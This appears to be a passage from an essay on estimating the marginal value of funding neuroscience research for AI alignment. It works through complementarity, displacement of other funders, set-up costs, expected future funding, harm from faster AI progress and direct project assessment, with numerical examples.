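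*When causes multiply* also shows that the best way to divide money between complements is in the ratio a to b. At the 5% share assumed earlier, NIH spends $525 million a year on research that bears on an alignment question. Even if b is 20 times a, the best split would put about $25 million of the combined $527 million into the safety side. The safety side actually gets $2 million, so under these assumptions the next dollar achieves about 13 times as much there as it would in the NIH research.

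Carl, a commenter on the post, objected that multiplication rarely matters when comparing whole causes, because a donor usually changes the world's total effort by too small a percentage to affect the value of anything else. He argued that diminishing returns within each cause matter much more. This is a good objection for global health, but it is weaker here because a donor with $2 million a year could double the direct effort, though not noticeably change NIH's budget.

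Most real portfolios contain both kinds of work. For each proposal, the estimator can ask whether it would become less useful if NIH doubled its funding for the same topic. New recordings of a popular circuit probably would, but a project that uses existing recordings probably wouldn't. Application seems to have become the scarcer of the two, at least for Byrnes.

The same distinction applies within the field. A reader of Leech's essay pointed out that neglecting an area does little harm if another can replace it, but a lot if the solution needs both. If safe AI requires knowing both how brains learn and what they find rewarding, a large total for learning can't make up for a small one for social drives, and adding the two totals together would hide the shortage.

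Cobb-Douglas exaggerates how much the inputs depend on each other. It implies that output is zero if either input is zero, yet alignment researchers made progress before anyone gave them brain data. The function is a reasonable model only of work that combines both inputs.

### Displacing other funders

A grant achieves less if someone else would have paid for the same work. How much less depends on what the other funder does with the money it saves.

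Suppose a donor funds a project that otherwise had a 40% chance of finding another funder, and each dollar spent on the project is worth one unit to alignment. If the other funder also cares about AI safety, it might spend the saved money on a project worth 0.8 units per dollar. The donor's grant is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.92 units per dollar. But if the other funder is NIH, the saved money returns to neuroscience in general, where a dollar had a weight of 0.3% in the earlier example. The grant is then worth about 0.60 units per dollar.

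A safety donor should therefore worry more about displacing funding from NIH than from the Foresight Institute. Contacting the Foresight Institute is still worthwhile, because two donors who know each other's plans can avoid leaving another good project unfunded.

A grant can also displace work that would have been done later. Cotton-Barratt observes that the average value of research would be the right guide only if work that people don't do now could never be done. Usually someone does it later, so a grant makes the result arrive sooner. Suppose a donor can get a result to alignment researchers in five years, when NIH's grantees would have delivered it in eight. If there is a 14% chance each year that developers settle the design of advanced AI, the result has a 47% chance of arriving in time with the grant and 30% without it. The grant adds 17 percentage points, a little over a third of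 what it would add if nobody else would ever do the work.

A small grant can also attract money from other funders. It might pay for the pilot data that a laboratory needs to win a much larger award from NIH. Most of that award would otherwise have gone to another neuroscience project, so the small grant adds only the difference in value between the two projects.

### Fields too small to absorb money

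If returns are logarithmic, the first dollars in a field are the most valuable, and the very first is infinitely valuable. *Against neglectedness* raises a related problem with the three-factor method. When nobody works on a problem, any contribution is an infinite percentage increase, so solvability is undefined. Counting indirect effort avoids the infinity, because almost every question about the brain has received some money, but it doesn't show whether a small grant would achieve anything.

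Šimčikas's essay on set-up costs, *A cause can be too neglected*, explains why another dollar might not do more good in a neglected area. People entering a new area have no experts to learn from, and a new organisation has to start with beginners. They may also struggle to raise money for a problem that donors have never heard of. In an established area, a donor can pay an existing organisation to do more of what it already does well.

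Suppose a new laboratory has to spend $1 million on a microscope, permits and training before it can record anything useful. A $300,000 grant, near the top of the Foresight Institute's typical range, would produce no data by itself. A $3 million grant would leave $2 million for research. One reader of the essay therefore suggested measuring neglectedness for an extra investment of a particular size rather than for an extra dollar.

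A small donor can often avoid the set-up cost by adding to an experiment that is already funded. If a laboratory is about to test how rats respond to cocaine, $100,000 might pay for an extra group of rats that can choose the company of another rat over the drug. The laboratory's trained staff and working equipment would then also produce data on a social drive, as long as the money arrives before the experiment starts.

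Some projects have value only when they are complete. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems" and gives vaccines as an example. Another example is whole-brain emulation, at least if the aim is a working copy of a person. Here, other people's spending can raise the value of the next dollar. Suppose a $30 million brain map would be useless until finished. The last $3 million buys the whole benefit if other funders have already paid $27 million, but the same $3 million buys nothing if nobody else will pay. In practice, few projects are so extreme, since part of a brain map can still be useful to people who study that region.

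80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales, but is unsure because early projects also show whether a problem deserves more work. For example, a failed $200,000 pilot could save a later funder from spending $20 million on the same idea.

### Allowing for future funding

Research funded this year may compete with, or build on, work that others fund over the next decade. 80,000 Hours has no general method of accounting for this later work, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now.

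One tempting shortcut is to add expected future money to the present total. Marblestone and Payne's proposal for $30 million a year, with a 10% chance of success, would raise the expected total from $2 million to $5 million. Dividing by $5 million makes the next dollar worth 40% of its present value. But the total will never be $5 million under these assumptions. There is a 90% chance that it stays at $2 million and a 10% chance that it becomes $32 million. Averaging the marginal values in those two cases gives 91% of the present value:

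0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 ÷ 32) = 0.91

The estimator should calculate the marginal value of another dollar in each possible future and then average the results. Averaging the futures first makes an unlikely windfall look much more important than it is.

This calculation treats the new money as a substitute. But if Congress did pay for brain maps, someone who had spent the previous two years learning to turn wiring diagrams into reward functions would become more valuable. *Against neglectedness* similarly argues that some fields need a lot of groundwork before anyone can identify the easy opportunities, so returns may rise before they fall. A donor who expects a large increase in data might therefore fund methods and training now and leave the recordings to others.

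Unknown funders are another reason to avoid extreme scores. 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless it has searched thoroughly. The low end of the narrow total is $0.7 million, which is below that minimum, so an estimator who hasn't contacted the main funders should probably not use that figure.

### Subtracting the harm from faster AI progress

A relevance weight is never negative, so a funder has to subtract any harm from faster AI progress separately. In the discussion of his essay, Leech credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with observing that work on designing reward signals can help make AI both safer and more capable. Leech adds that rapid progress on rewards could do harm without matching progress on inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to adopt the goal its designers rewarded.

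For each project, the funder can calculate:

net marginal value = safety benefit − harm from faster progress

Suppose a $1 million project on how brains learn from reward would bring 10 units of safety benefit and 4 of harm, while a project of the same size on how drives fade once satisfied would bring 8 units of benefit and 0.5 of harm. The second project has the higher net value, 7.5 units compared with 6, even though its benefit is smaller.

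When an estimate includes harm, crowding can make a project's net value negative, rather than only reducing its benefits. If effective effort were three times what the funder had thought, and k stayed the same, the benefits would fall to 3.3 and 2.7 units. The harms would not necessarily fall too, because they depend on how much research is already speeding up AI. If they stayed the same, the first project would have a net value of about −0.7 units, while the second would still be worth 2.2.

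The harm from any one grant may be small, because so many people already work on making AI more capable. If returns to capabilities research are also logarithmic, one more neuroscience grant changes AI capabilities by a tiny percentage. This argument is convincing for a typical grant, but less so for one that might explain how the brain learns from so few examples, which AI companies very much want to know.

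Garfinkel also saw a benefit in the overlap. If companies can't profit from a system until it does roughly what people want, they have a strong reason to pay for some alignment work themselves. Leech worried that methods good enough for weak systems might fail for strong ones, and that the work could speed up the development of stronger systems.

A funder should count only the harm that its own grant would add. NIH's grants may speed up AI too, but NIH will make them regardless of what a safety donor funds, so the donor shouldn't count their harm.

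### Assessing projects directly

Given all these adjustments, a funder might reasonably skip neglectedness and judge each project by what it would achieve. *Against neglectedness* argues for this, correctly noting that the percentage increase in resources cancels out of the three-factor formula, so an estimator could replace it with any nonzero number and get the same answer. Oesterheld similarly notes that under idealised definitions the product of the three factors equals expected value, but that the factors are then no longer a shortcut.

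The essay also argues that a spending total is weaker evidence than even a brief look at the field. Relying on a total assumes that people have already taken the best opportunities, and often they haven't. By the essay's count, only four of the 76 British animal charities on one list appeared to focus on factory farming, which many effective altruists consider by far the most important problem animals currently face. A donor who saw only the charities' combined budget would have missed that gap. There could be a similar gap in research on social drives that NIH's total neuroscience budget doesn't show.

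One compromise is to count only the money behind a particular approach, as *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* recommends. For example, a funder could count how many laboratories record from the circuits behind parental care and ignore the rest of neuroscience. This is more informative than a broad total, as long as the funder also assesses scale for that approach alone.

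Direct assessment is also difficult. *Doing Prioritization Better* (2025) discusses why effective altruists don't estimate the cost-effectiveness of every possible project and fund the best. Most of their organisations choose among a few broad areas and then compare projects within them. 80,000 Hours considers direct estimates sensible where people have measured the results of past projects, but extremely hard for original research, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Brain research for alignment is a clear example, since no study has measured how much any neuroscience project reduced the risks of AI.

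But solvability is just as hard to measure, and it concerns a whole field rather than a project with a plan, a budget and named staff. Once a funder has proposals to compare, the critics are mostly right. A broad count is more useful earlier, when a funder is deciding which fields to investigate.

For example, a funder with $1 million might receive 20 proposals and pay two reviewers $1,000 each to assess every one. The reviews would cost $40,000, or 4% of the budget. The reviewers would estimate each project's chance of success, its value if it succeeds, the chance that nobody else would pay for it and the harm it might do. For two proposals that each cost $200,000, they might give these answers:

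| | New recordings of a social circuit | A reward function built from existing recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 10% |
| Value if it succeeds | 100 units | 150 units |
| Chance that nobody else would pay | 50% | 90% |
| Expected harm | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Net value | 9 units | 10.5 units |

The net value is the first three numbers multiplied together, minus the harm. For simplicity, the calculation ignores what another funder would do with any money it saved, and counts the harm in full even if someone else would have done the work. The reviewers need to know who else might fund each project, and the list of funders behind the narrow total would help them find out. They don't need to decide whether the field receives $2 million, $33.5 million or $10.5 billion.

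The two results are close, and reviewers' estimates of the value of success could easily differ tenfold, so the choice may depend on who would do the work. *Against neglectedness* argues that a small number of people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems. If one applicant understands both hypothalamic circuits and machine learning, that could reasonably outweigh a difference of 1.5 units.
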